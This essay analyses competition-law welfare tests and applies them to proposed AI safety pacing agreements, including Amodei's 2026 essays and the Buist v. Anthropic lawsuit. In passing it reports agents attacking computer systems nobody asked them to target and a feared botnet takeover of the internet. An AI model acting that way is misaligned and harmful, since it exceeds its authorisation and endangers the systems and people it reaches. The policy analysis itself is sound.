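None of these versions adds up the gains and losses in the household-product example. The entrant's exclusion matters most, and it makes little difference whether the harm from it is €1m or €10m. Wu lists manipulation of a standards process among the methods that should arouse suspicion. Under his approach, if the manufacturers chose the common design to keep the entrant out, the agreement should fail even if buyers gained €20m. If they chose it because it was better, he would probably accept it, while Steinbaum and Stucke might still object that it closed the market to a competitor.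 The workers and suppliers have a complaint if the manufacturers stopped competing for them, but the residents do not, because noise is not a loss of competition.

Steinbaum and Stucke point out that farmers on tight margins may pollute more and that low wages in a town may raise costs for taxpayers. Their rule could prevent such harms by stopping the buyer from pushing down farmers' prices or workers' wages, but it would do nothing about harms with other causes, such as noise from a plant.

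### A citizen-wide test

An authority would need something like what the OECD calls a citizen's welfare standard to count the residents. This standard covers people as workers, neighbours, business owners and consumers. No country applies it in full. Australia lets firms seek advance approval for agreements whose public benefits outweigh the harm to the public, and has used this procedure for joint purchases of renewable electricity. South African law covers effects on employment and small businesses. When Heineken bought the drinks company Distell and a related brewing business, the tribunal required Heineken to sell a cider brand to preserve competition. The tribunal also limited job cuts and required fair wages, a new brewery and support for small local suppliers.

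Under a citizen-wide test, the household-product agreement fails by €1.5m. But such a test can also permit agreements that narrower tests would block. In an OECD example, four firms jointly plan their purchases of a polluting ingredient so that fewer factories need to run. Emissions fall, some towns lose jobs, and the firms may find it easier to collude on price. An authority applying a process test would probably refuse permission, while one applying a citizen-wide test might grant it if the environmental gain outweighed the lost jobs and any price rise.

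The word "citizen" also limits whose harms the test counts. The workers on the banana plantations and the people living near the cotton fields are not citizens of the countries where shoppers buy the products. If the test covers only the authority's own public, it excludes them as completely as the fair-share condition does.

### A smaller fair share

*Horizontal agreements between companies* (Holmes, 2021), a joint submission with the environmental law charity ClientEarth, instead proposes keeping the fair-share condition but dropping the requirement of full compensation. Like the ACM, it argues that a fair share need not be a full one. It cites the Commission's 1999 decision on washing machines, *CECED*, which said that environmental benefits to society would give consumers a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing.

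Holmes and ClientEarth argue mainly that polluters should pay. If airlines agree to switch to cleaner fuel, frequent fliers and business-class passengers bear most of the cost while everyone benefits. Holmes and ClientEarth consider that fair because those passengers' demand causes the pollution. As a fallback, they would accept the ACM's exception for agreements that reduce environmental damage, extended to social goals. They rely on the indispensability and no-elimination conditions to prevent abuse, and would not normally excuse firms that cooperate merely to do what the law already requires.

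The proposal would count more public benefits but has no rule for subtracting public harms. Suppose the household product's new design is worth only €0.45 more to buyers, so that they lose €0.5m, but it also prevents €3m of climate damage. Under the proposal, the agreement could meet the fair-share condition even though the workers, suppliers, entrant and residents lose as much as before and all the gains and losses add up to −€1m. Requiring full compensation would have blocked the agreement because buyers lose, which would also have protected the other four groups. Relaxing that requirement removes this protection.

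Holmes and ClientEarth say it is unfair for producers and their customers to impose costs on people who don't use the product. Applied consistently, that principle would go further than the proposal and require the manufacturers to compensate the residents for their €1.5m loss as well.

### The worked example under each test

The table uses the original figures, with buyers gaining €2m.

| Test | Whose gains and losses it counts | Result | Outcome |
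|---|---|---:|---|
| Fair-share condition with full compensation | Buyers | +€2.0m | Passes |
| Smaller fair share (Holmes and ClientEarth) | Buyers, plus benefits to the public | +€2.0m | Passes |
| Total welfare, narrow | Buyers, manufacturers and entrant | +€5.0m | Passes |
| Total welfare, all market participants | The same, plus workers and suppliers | €0 | Breaks even |
| Trading-partner welfare | Buyers, workers and suppliers | −€3.0m | Fails |
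| Worker welfare as a separate ground | Workers | −€3.0m | Fails |
| Competitive process | No sum | None | Depends on how and why the design excludes the entrant |
| Citizen-wide | All six groups | −€1.5m | Fails |

The agreement fails both the trading-partner and citizen-wide tests, but for different reasons. The trading-partner test shows a €3m deficit only because it leaves out the manufacturers' €4m gain. Including that gain would give a €1m surplus. The citizen-wide test does include it but still shows a deficit, because the entrant and the residents lose €2.5m between them.

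### Objections and replies

The OECD expects broad tests to be harder to apply and their outcomes harder to predict, since an authority has more effects to measure and weigh. It thinks a process test might be the simplest, if firms can tell how authorities will decide. Steinbaum and Stucke admit that this is a difficulty for their rule, because it shifts the argument to what counts as an effective competitive process.

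Supporters of change reply that the present standard isn't clear either. Jonathan Kanter, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, joked in a speech (*Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*) that five experts asked to define consumer welfare will often give six answers. Counting more people also doesn't always make measurement harder. A firm has payroll records that show what its workers earn, whereas the value of a better design to its buyers has to be estimated. Measurement gets much harder when an authority has to put a price on noise or climate change.

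A second objection is that a process test would shelter inefficient firms. Wu answers that weak enforcement can do that too, by leaving in place barriers that protect a complacent incumbent from better firms. This is a good answer in the case of plastic conduit, which steel makers kept out of the electrical code. It is less convincing where a small firm can't match the costs of a large one. Steinbaum and Stucke would excuse a dominant firm whose power comes solely from its ability, research, natural advantages or economies of scale, but few large firms could prove that nothing else contributed.

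The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) argues that nobody has settled how to weigh workers' losses against consumers' gains, and that the American agencies' refusal to offset them has a questionable basis in case law. In the household-product example, the sign of the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, the market participants' gains and losses sum to zero. If a worker's euro counts for 1.1 and everyone else's for 1, the result is −€0.3m, and if a worker's euro counts for 0.9, it is +€0.3m. Economics can't determine which weight is right, but the fair-share condition isn't neutral on the question, because it gives workers a weight of zero.

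Dorsey, Rybnicek and Wright, in the same issue of the CPI Antitrust Chronicle as Wu, object most strongly to the discretion that vague goals give officials. They argue that if an agency can justify almost any decision, firms will spend more on lobbying it for protection from competitors, and the public will find it harder to hold it to account. They point to the Federal Trade Commission before about 1980, which critics across the political spectrum considered ineffective and politicised. That history is a strong reason not to ask an agency to promote "individual autonomy and well-being", but a weaker reason to reject a trading-partner test, which adds two groups whose losses can be measured and introduces no new political aims.

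Germany leaves some of these choices to a politician. A Bundeskartellamt official interviewed in the same issue explained that the economics minister can clear a merger the authority has prohibited if benefits to the economy as a whole, or an overriding public interest, outweigh the loss of competition. Past reasons have included jobs, health research and energy security. This makes an elected government responsible for the decision. On this account, however, the minister cannot block a merger that destroys jobs but leaves competition intact.

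### Which harms would still need a new test

Existing law is enough for plain buyer cartels. Hovenkamp points out that the American statutes have always covered buyers, including employers, as well as sellers, so amending them to say so would mainly remind judges of this. In Europe the Commission fined the ethylene buyers, and Delivery Hero and Glovo, without having to show that consumers paid more.

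Some writers doubt that courts apply the law so evenly. The International Center for Law & Economics says that civil claimants in American labour cases must show harm to downstream consumers. That seems too sweeping, since Weinstein (2026) cites the Penguin Random House merger as a case where the court considered harm to other trading partners. Masterman (2016), in *The Customer Is Not Always Right*, complains more modestly that courts often let buyers do what they would forbid sellers to do. If he is right, judges may need to apply the present rules more consistently before legislators write new ones.

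A trading-partner or worker test would make the most difference where an agreement has a real benefit. In those cases the law can recognise the restriction and still excuse it without counting the losses of workers or suppliers. The supermarket chains that stopped hiring one another's warehouse staff could point to €4m of savings for shoppers, and the fair-share calculation might then ignore the workers' loss. The fruit cooperative faces a similar problem when jam makers openly bargain as a group and pass on part of the discount.

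A process test would mainly help excluded rivals whose products have not yet reached the market. The small helmet maker would no longer need to prove whether its cheaper process had a 40 or a 50 percent chance of working. It would instead have to show that the certificate suppressed competition, which would still be hard if the large makers sincerely believed in the certificate.

Only a citizen-wide test would count the neighbours' noise or the councils' €90m bill, and it would apply only if someone first found an agreement that restricted competition. A noise limit or a charge on throwaway bottles would usually work better for these harms, because it also binds a firm that acts alone.

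## AI safety agreements proposed or made, and who is outside them

A legal limit, such as one on noise, binds a firm whether or not it has agreed to it. The United States has no such limit on how fast a company may improve its AI models. In September 2026 the head of one leading developer proposed that the companies slow down together, with the government's permission. Such a pacing agreement would be between competitors, but it could also affect smaller developers, people who rely on openly published models, and members of the public who never buy an AI subscription. By early December several developers had announced joint work on safety, and four subscribers had sued them, alleging that they had also agreed to slow down.

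### A scheme for coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the most developed scheme for a joint pause in 2023. It covers frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. As Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets it out, it has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon.
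2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when certain safety thresholds have been reached.

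The third step causes the trouble with competition law, because one company's product comes off the market when another company fails a test. How serious this is depends on what the companies have promised. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the first, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In the second, the developers sign a contract with one another. In the third, each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to stop when any of them fails. In the fourth, the law requires the pause.

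Felstead sees little antitrust risk in the first version, because nobody has agreed to anything, and none in the fourth, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A contract between the developers could count as a plain restriction of output, which American courts normally condemn without considering the justification. The shared auditor is easier to defend but still carries some antitrust risk. Felstead later pointed out that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also good evidence of an agreement between competitors.

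Only the fourth version could stop a developer that had signed nothing from working. Under the first three, it could keep training but would lose access to the research that the signatories stopped publishing. That would hurt a small laboratory more than a large one with its own safety team.

### What developers had already agreed

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which large developers cooperate on safety. Felstead lists its members in 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of them American. The Forum supports independent research through a safety fund, and in March 2025 announced a voluntary agreement to share information between firms. The companies have published very little about how the sharing works, so a developer outside the Forum can't easily tell whether it is missing routine advice or a warning about a flaw in its own model.

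In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also ran their own internal safety tests on each other's models. They tested only models that were already public, so the exercise could not have delayed a release. OpenAI's charter goes further. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Merely stopping would be a unilateral act, but Felstead notes that helping a competitor presumably requires the competitor's consent. The charter doesn't define such a project or specify how close it must be.

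None of these arrangements limits how fast anyone improves a model. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

### Amodei's plan of September 2026

In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He had changed his mind by 12 September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay (Amodei, 2026) calls for a slowdown and gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months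 a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

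- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

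Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. The possible pacing agreement, which is part of the second step, would bind only frontier companies in democracies. Chinese developers would therefore be included only through the third step, if at all, and smaller developers are not party to any of the steps.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible thing to tell a company that fears losing customers. It is also close to what a competition authority looks for, because that fear normally makes companies improve their products.

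### The waiver and who answered

Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He asked the American government to "mediate or at least enable" the cooperation, either through a standards body or by issuing waivers, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes the waiver as narrow, letting competitors hold certain safety conversations. Governments would need to permit these talks but would not have to take part.

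Permission to talk would not let companies agree to slow down. Two companies could share information about a dangerous capability and still race to release a model. To agree on a release date, they would need a wider exemption or a court that accepted safety as a justification, which the Supreme Court refused to do for the engineers in 1978. It is unclear how far the companies' private requests went. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

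Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted only that "Dario is right". Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also reported. This statement from a competitor was the best public evidence of what Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was doing.

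Lehane also disagreed with Amodei about the law. He did not expect to need a waiver, because airlines may already share sensitive information for safety reasons and the Obama administration had cleared companies to share information about cyberattacks. These precedents support exchanging warnings but do little to support a promise to release fewer models, because they involve sharing information rather than agreeing to limit output.

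Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, wrote that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want to join an OPEC-style group of AI producers, and that technology executives seemed to be cutthroat competitors by nature.

In July, before the essay appeared, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to attach an exemption to defence legislation. People were still debating the need for an exemption on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of contributors about it in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The European Commission cannot grant individual waivers because it gave up that system in 2004.

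### What the November essay adds

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which turned from waivers towards legislation. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier generally. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

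Anthropic adopted a version of the speed limit itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part commentary. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. The company mainly wanted time to secure the model's trained parameters and to work on its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

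These are one company's decisions, so they need no waiver. They also show roughly how much a company will do alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is much less than the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

Part of the first step has also been taken. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

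### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after the first essay. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as paying users. They claim harm as buyers, because a subscription is worth less if the model behind it improves more slowly. Suppose a better model would have been worth an extra $2 a month to a subscriber, and an agreement delayed it by six months. The subscriber has lost $12, or $36 if damages are tripled. The total across millions of subscribers would be large, but the plaintiffs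 would have to show when the better model would otherwise have arrived.

The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and say that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. According to Stan, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they meant to go ahead anyway.

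The evidence that the companies were in contact is stronger than the evidence that they made an agreement. Lehane confirmed weeks of joint work, but he said the aim was to prioritise safety, which might mean shared tests and no agreement on speed. Altman's statement could be an acceptance or just an opinion. American courts do not treat companies as conspirators merely because they watch each other and behave similarly. But a court can infer an agreement without a signed contract, and internal documents could provide the missing evidence if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them.

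The plaintiffs complain that the companies did privately what only a government may order. They don't allege that the safety fears are fake, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The plaintiffs hope to represent other people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Google's AI subscriptions. When Levine (2026) last updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* on 3 October, the court had not certified such a class and the allegations remained untested.

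The plaintiffs include no excluded developers or workers. Workers could gain or lose from a slower pace of AI development, and a subscriber's lawsuit does not cover either effect. Amodei lists economic disruption among the risks of AI, so a slower pace might help people whose jobs it threatens. But if companies stopped racing, fewer of them might compete to hire an AI researcher.

### Whether a slowdown hurts the developers left out

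A slowdown agreed by the leading AI developers harms subscribers but can help competitors outside the agreement catch up, which gives those competitors less reason to sue. Suppose an open-weight developer, which publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify its models, is twelve months behind the leaders and improves at the same speed. If the leaders go at half speed for a year and the outsider does not, the gap shrinks to six months. The outsider gains less if it depends on learning from the leaders' newest models.

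The danger to outsiders comes from the other things the companies might agree on or ask for, such as standards that everyone must meet.

| Arrangement | Status | Who takes part or would be bound |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum information sharing | Agreed in 2025, voluntary | Participating members |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has started; OpenAI has promised to match it | Each company that commits itself |
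| Common standards and limits on the pace | Proposed in September 2026 | Frontier companies in democratic countries |
| Five-part American law | Proposed in November 2026 | Frontier companies under American law |
| Agreement to slow improvement | Alleged in *Buist* | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google |

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objected that companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time are "asking for barriers to entry" that would protect them from challenge. The Trump administration called the exemption bid "moat-digging", a moat being business slang for whatever keeps competitors away. The administration opposes most AI regulation, so its suspicion isn't purely a judgment about competition. But the mechanism Ferguson described is real, and the helmet makers' certificate worked the same way, since a test that a large firm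 can easily afford can cost a small one its whole profit.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objected as an outsider. He said that a few dominant companies wanted to set the rules for everyone else and called the plan "a cartel by another name". He has a commercial interest in saying so, as the makers of the gas burner and the plastic conduit had in their complaints, but he could still be right.

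Open-weight developers also worry that a safety standard could exclude them. Parekh's second *AI* post (2026) describes China and open-source AI as the division underlying the whole debate, with Amodei on one side and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on the other. Amodei wants to keep American controls on exports to China, while Huang's company gains from having more developers to sell chips to. The difficulty for open weights is partly technical. A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it, or wait 14 days before using it in research. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can do neither, because other people have copies. Outside evaluators could still test an open-weight model before publication. But a standard that required developers to be able to stop a model after release would exclude open weights however safe the model was, much as a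 rule about foam thickness excludes an inflatable helmet.

### Who should set the pace

Other critics care less about the terms than about who decides them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks even a sincere executive cannot be relied on to restrain his own industry. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he also questions Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. He replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas embedded evaluators can publish their findings but have no such power behind them.

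Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, wrote in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies were asking for a regulator of their own, a ban on state rules and immunity from the laws against collusion. The claim about state rules does not fit Amodei's November essay, in which he wrote that a federal law should mostly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

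Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a structure for the companies' safety talks until there is real leadership in Washington. On their position, one can want developers to warn one another about dangerous models and still refuse to let them decide, free from antitrust law, how those warnings should affect the market. The waiver debate tends to treat these two issues as one.

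### How the developers reply

Amodei thinks the rules should not fall on small companies. Lawfare summarises his position as wanting regulation to reduce the hurdles for smaller companies that do not work at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that OpenAI supports, would likewise require only the top laboratories to accept independent audits. This approach suits a start-up that builds a tool for dentists, but it is less reassuring for a small laboratory that hopes to catch up with Anthropic, because the rules would start to apply at about the moment it became a serious competitor. The effect on such a laboratory would depend largely on where legislators drew the line and whether compliance costs rose with a company's size.

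The second reply concerns why the companies want to coordinate. Felstead reports Anthropic's view that a company which paused alone would only change who was in front, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A useful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges.

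The two replies conflict. If the rules spare every company behind the frontier, those companies can catch up while the leaders wait, which is the outcome Anthropic fears. Extending the rules to anyone who might catch up would burden the competitors that Ferguson and Gomez want to protect. A moving threshold might ease the problem by exempting a developer until its models approach a dangerous level of capability, regardless of who is leading. But someone would have to measure that level, and the incumbents have the most experience doing so.

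The companies can also argue that waiting for legislators takes too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said in September that it would be challenging to get anything done in the near term. Slow legislation is a better reason for companies to act in the meantime, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, than for giving them a lasting exemption.

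Amodei's comments on liability may be the most useful part of his reply for people who neither build nor buy AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. A hospital hacked by an AI agent could then sue the developer without being its customer. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. A company can pay for a hospital's ruined computers, but none could cover the worst disasters that Amodei describes.

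## Whether the fair-share condition would catch an exclusionary AI safety agreement

If no company could pay for the damage from the worst AI disasters, the leading developers have a reason to agree on precautions. European law would probably apply to such agreements even if every company involved were American, because AI products are sold worldwide. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies under Article 101.

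### The promise to stop competing

One of their hardest cases was the clause in OpenAI's charter about helping a safety-conscious competitor that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. They imagined OpenAI and such a competitor pooling their research, and tested the partnership against each of the four conditions.

The claimed benefit would be a safer and more thoroughly tested AI system. The partners would have to show that this benefit came directly from their agreement, which would be difficult if they argued that the agreement made AI safer because they no longer had to race. Competition law generally presumes that competition gives consumers better products, including safer ones, so the partners would need evidence that it makes AI less safe. Hua and Belfield suggest relying on ordinary cost savings, such as economies of scale, because these are easier to prove.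 A safety agreement might then pass because of savings that have little to do with safety.

In one analysis, the consumers for the fair-share condition are the users of the eventual AI technology. Under the indispensability condition, the partners would have to explain why closer monitoring or auditing would not work just as well.

The no-elimination condition creates what they call a catch-22. If a larger number of viable competitors stay outside the partnership, it is more likely to be lawful but slows the race less. They recommend a partnership wide enough to slow the race while preserving some competition, but they don't specify how much competition should remain.

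Hua and Belfield's safest advice is to act alone, because Article 101 does not apply to decisions a company makes independently. One of their examples is putting employees on leave, so a lab could slow down at its researchers' expense without having to satisfy any of the four conditions. But if several labs publicly announced matching promises, an authority could treat the announcements as an agreement. Hua and Belfield cite a case in which the Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had breached Article 101 by announcing future price rises. The public statements behind the *Buist* lawsuit could raise the same question in Europe.

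The next three agreements are hypothetical, and so are all their figures.

### Agreement A: a cap on capability gains

Suppose four leading labs agree that their best models will improve only half as fast as before. Their 50 million EU subscribers each lose €24 a year because better models arrive later, for a total of €1.2bn a year. The cap also takes one percentage point off the yearly chance of an AI disaster that would do €200bn of damage, which is worth €2bn a year on average. Suppose also that 60 percent of the damage would fall on people who use the labs' models.

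| Cut in the yearly chance of disaster | Half a point | One point | Two points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average damage avoided per year | €1.0bn | €2.0bn | €4.0bn |
| Users' share (60%) | €0.6bn | €1.2bn | €2.4bn |
| Users' loss from slower progress | −€1.2bn | −€1.2bn | −€1.2bn |
| **Net effect on users** | **−€0.6bn** | **€0** | **+€1.2bn** |
| Fair-share condition | Not met | Just met | Met |

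Writing *D* for the damage, *s* for the users' share of it, *H* for the users' loss and Δ*p* for the cut in the yearly chance, the agreement needs

$$\Delta p \geq \frac{H}{sD} = \frac{1.2}{0.6 \times 200} = 0.01.$$

The assumed probability therefore determines the result, and nobody has data that could distinguish a cut of half a percentage point from one of two points. A court may also be reluctant to multiply a huge loss by a small probability. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 3 percent, a court that counted only effects more likely than not would value the benefit at zero and the subscribers' loss at the full €1.2bn. Counting only likely effects favoured the incumbents in the helmet example, but here it would count against them.

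The 60 percent figure is just as debatable. Fifty million subscribers are about 11 percent of the EU's population. If the damage fell evenly on everyone and only subscribers counted as users, the labs would need to cut the chance of disaster by 5.4 percentage points. Counting another 200 million people who use the models for free would raise the users' share to about 56 percent, but then those people's losses would count as well. If each of them lost €5 a year, the total loss would be €2.2bn, and the labs would need a cut of 2 points. If subscribers lose €1.2bn now but the cap prevents damage only five years later, a discount rate of 5 percent reduces the users' €1.2bn benefit in the middle column to €0.94bn, and the agreement fails.

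With a cut of two points, the agreement meets the condition however much outsiders lose. The slowdown might cost researchers, chipmakers and data suppliers €3bn a year in income, but users would still gain a net €1.2bn. The labs would keep part of that €3bn as savings, so it is not all a loss to society. The condition can also block a cap that does more good than harm. With a cut of 0.8 points, the cap avoids €1.6bn of damage a year and costs users €1.2bn, but it fails because users' share of the benefit is only €0.96bn.

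Agreement A limits technical development, as the carmakers' pact on exhaust cleaning did, so an authority would probably treat it as a restriction by object. The labs could not then use the public-interest exception, and would need to meet the other three conditions as well as the fair-share condition.

The labs would find it hard to prove the benefit. To judge by Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, Europe's top antitrust enforcer thinks competition reduces the risks of AI, which is the opposite of the labs' argument. The labs do have evidence that Hua and Belfield lacked in 2021, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. That attack shows that the agents were dangerous, but the labs would still have to show that slower progress would have prevented it.

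The labs have a better argument for acting together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the heads of the leading labs increasingly agreed that progress might soon have to slow, but that none of them could slow down alone. But even if the labs need a joint agreement, they may not need this one. Agreement A delays every improvement, including better translation and fewer mistakes in tax advice, although the disaster would come from a few capabilities such as hacking. An agreement to delay only models that failed a test for dangerous capabilities might save subscribers most of their €24. The labs could reply that a model that reasons better also hacks better, so they can't hold back one skill at a time. That is plausible, but they would have to prove it, and the agreement seems most likely to fail on the indispensability condition.

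**Chinese open-weight models.** In 2021 Hua and Belfield thought newcomers were unlikely to be realistic competitors to the leaders in advanced AI. Chinese labs have since come much closer. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months but now lead by 4 to 6. He attributed part of the change to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that in mid-2026 open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability.

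Chinese models belong in the relevant market if European customers would switch to them when the leading models got slightly worse. A hospital might refuse to send patient data to a company in China but be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers. If Chinese models are in the market, the four labs could argue that they had not eliminated competition.

This argument weakens their case on safety. Suppose the Chinese labs are five months behind and keep improving at full speed while the leaders move at half speed. They catch up in ten months. Subscribers can then switch, but the Chinese labs' models are about as dangerous as the leaders' own, and the cap has achieved much less. If the Chinese labs depend on distilling the leaders' models, they slow down too, so the safety benefit lasts longer but they put less pressure on the leaders.

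### Agreement B: audits and closed weights

In the second agreement, the four labs and the main cloud providers, which rent out computing power, promise to serve only models that have passed a €5m audit and whose weights (trained parameters) stay unpublished.

Again the consumers include the labs' 50 million subscribers. The five million people and firms that use open-weight models are consumers too if those models are in the same relevant market. Suppose the audits make the labs' models harder to hijack, which is worth €10 a year to each subscriber, or €500m in total. The users of open-weight models lose €80 a year each, or €400m in total, because they must now pay for a subscription or give up a model they had adapted to their needs.

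The condition counts this €400m but not the income that open-weight developers lose. It only partly protects the people who use open-weight models. Under the Commission's guidelines, the subscribers' gain offsets these users' loss, so consumers as a group gain €100m and the agreement passes. The users could rely on *European Superleague* to argue that they are a separate category that must also benefit. They might also do better if open-weight models formed a separate market, because the subscribers' gain would then not normally excuse their loss.

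Open-weight models may also help people who never use them, by limiting what the labs can charge. If the labs raised their price by €1 a month once these models were gone, subscribers would lose €600m a year, and consumers as a group would be €500m worse off. But as with the helmet certificate, the price would rise only after the alternative had disappeared, so the authority would have to rely on a forecast.

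The developers' lost income would be an especially poor measure of the harm, because a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it. A developer that rents computers to run its model is a customer of the cloud providers. Like the railroad at the bridge, it therefore has a better claim if they raise its price than if they refuse to serve it.

Smaller labs with closed models have a different problem, because the audit takes a much larger share of their revenue. If a subscription costs €240 a year, each leading lab earns about €3bn a year from its 12.5 million European subscribers and spends less than 0.2 percent of that on the audit. A lab with 100,000 subscribers earns €24m and spends 21 percent of it on the audit. The fair-share condition does not count that expense unless the small lab's customers pay more or lose the product.

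**The other conditions.** There is a real safety argument for closed weights. A developer can't block misuse of copies that other people run, and according to Just Security, users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's training to refuse dangerous requests. This is a strong reason to withhold a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but a weak one for withholding every small model used for harmless tasks such as translating recipes.

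Hua and Belfield suggested milder options for dangerous research, such as publishing a redacted version or sharing it only with trusted groups. A milder form of Agreement B would apply the closed-weight rule only to models above a certain capability level. Testers would have to try removing a model's safeguards before approving it, because users might do the same. The closed-weight rule might meet the indispensability condition for the most dangerous models, since nobody can recall published weights, but probably not for the rest.

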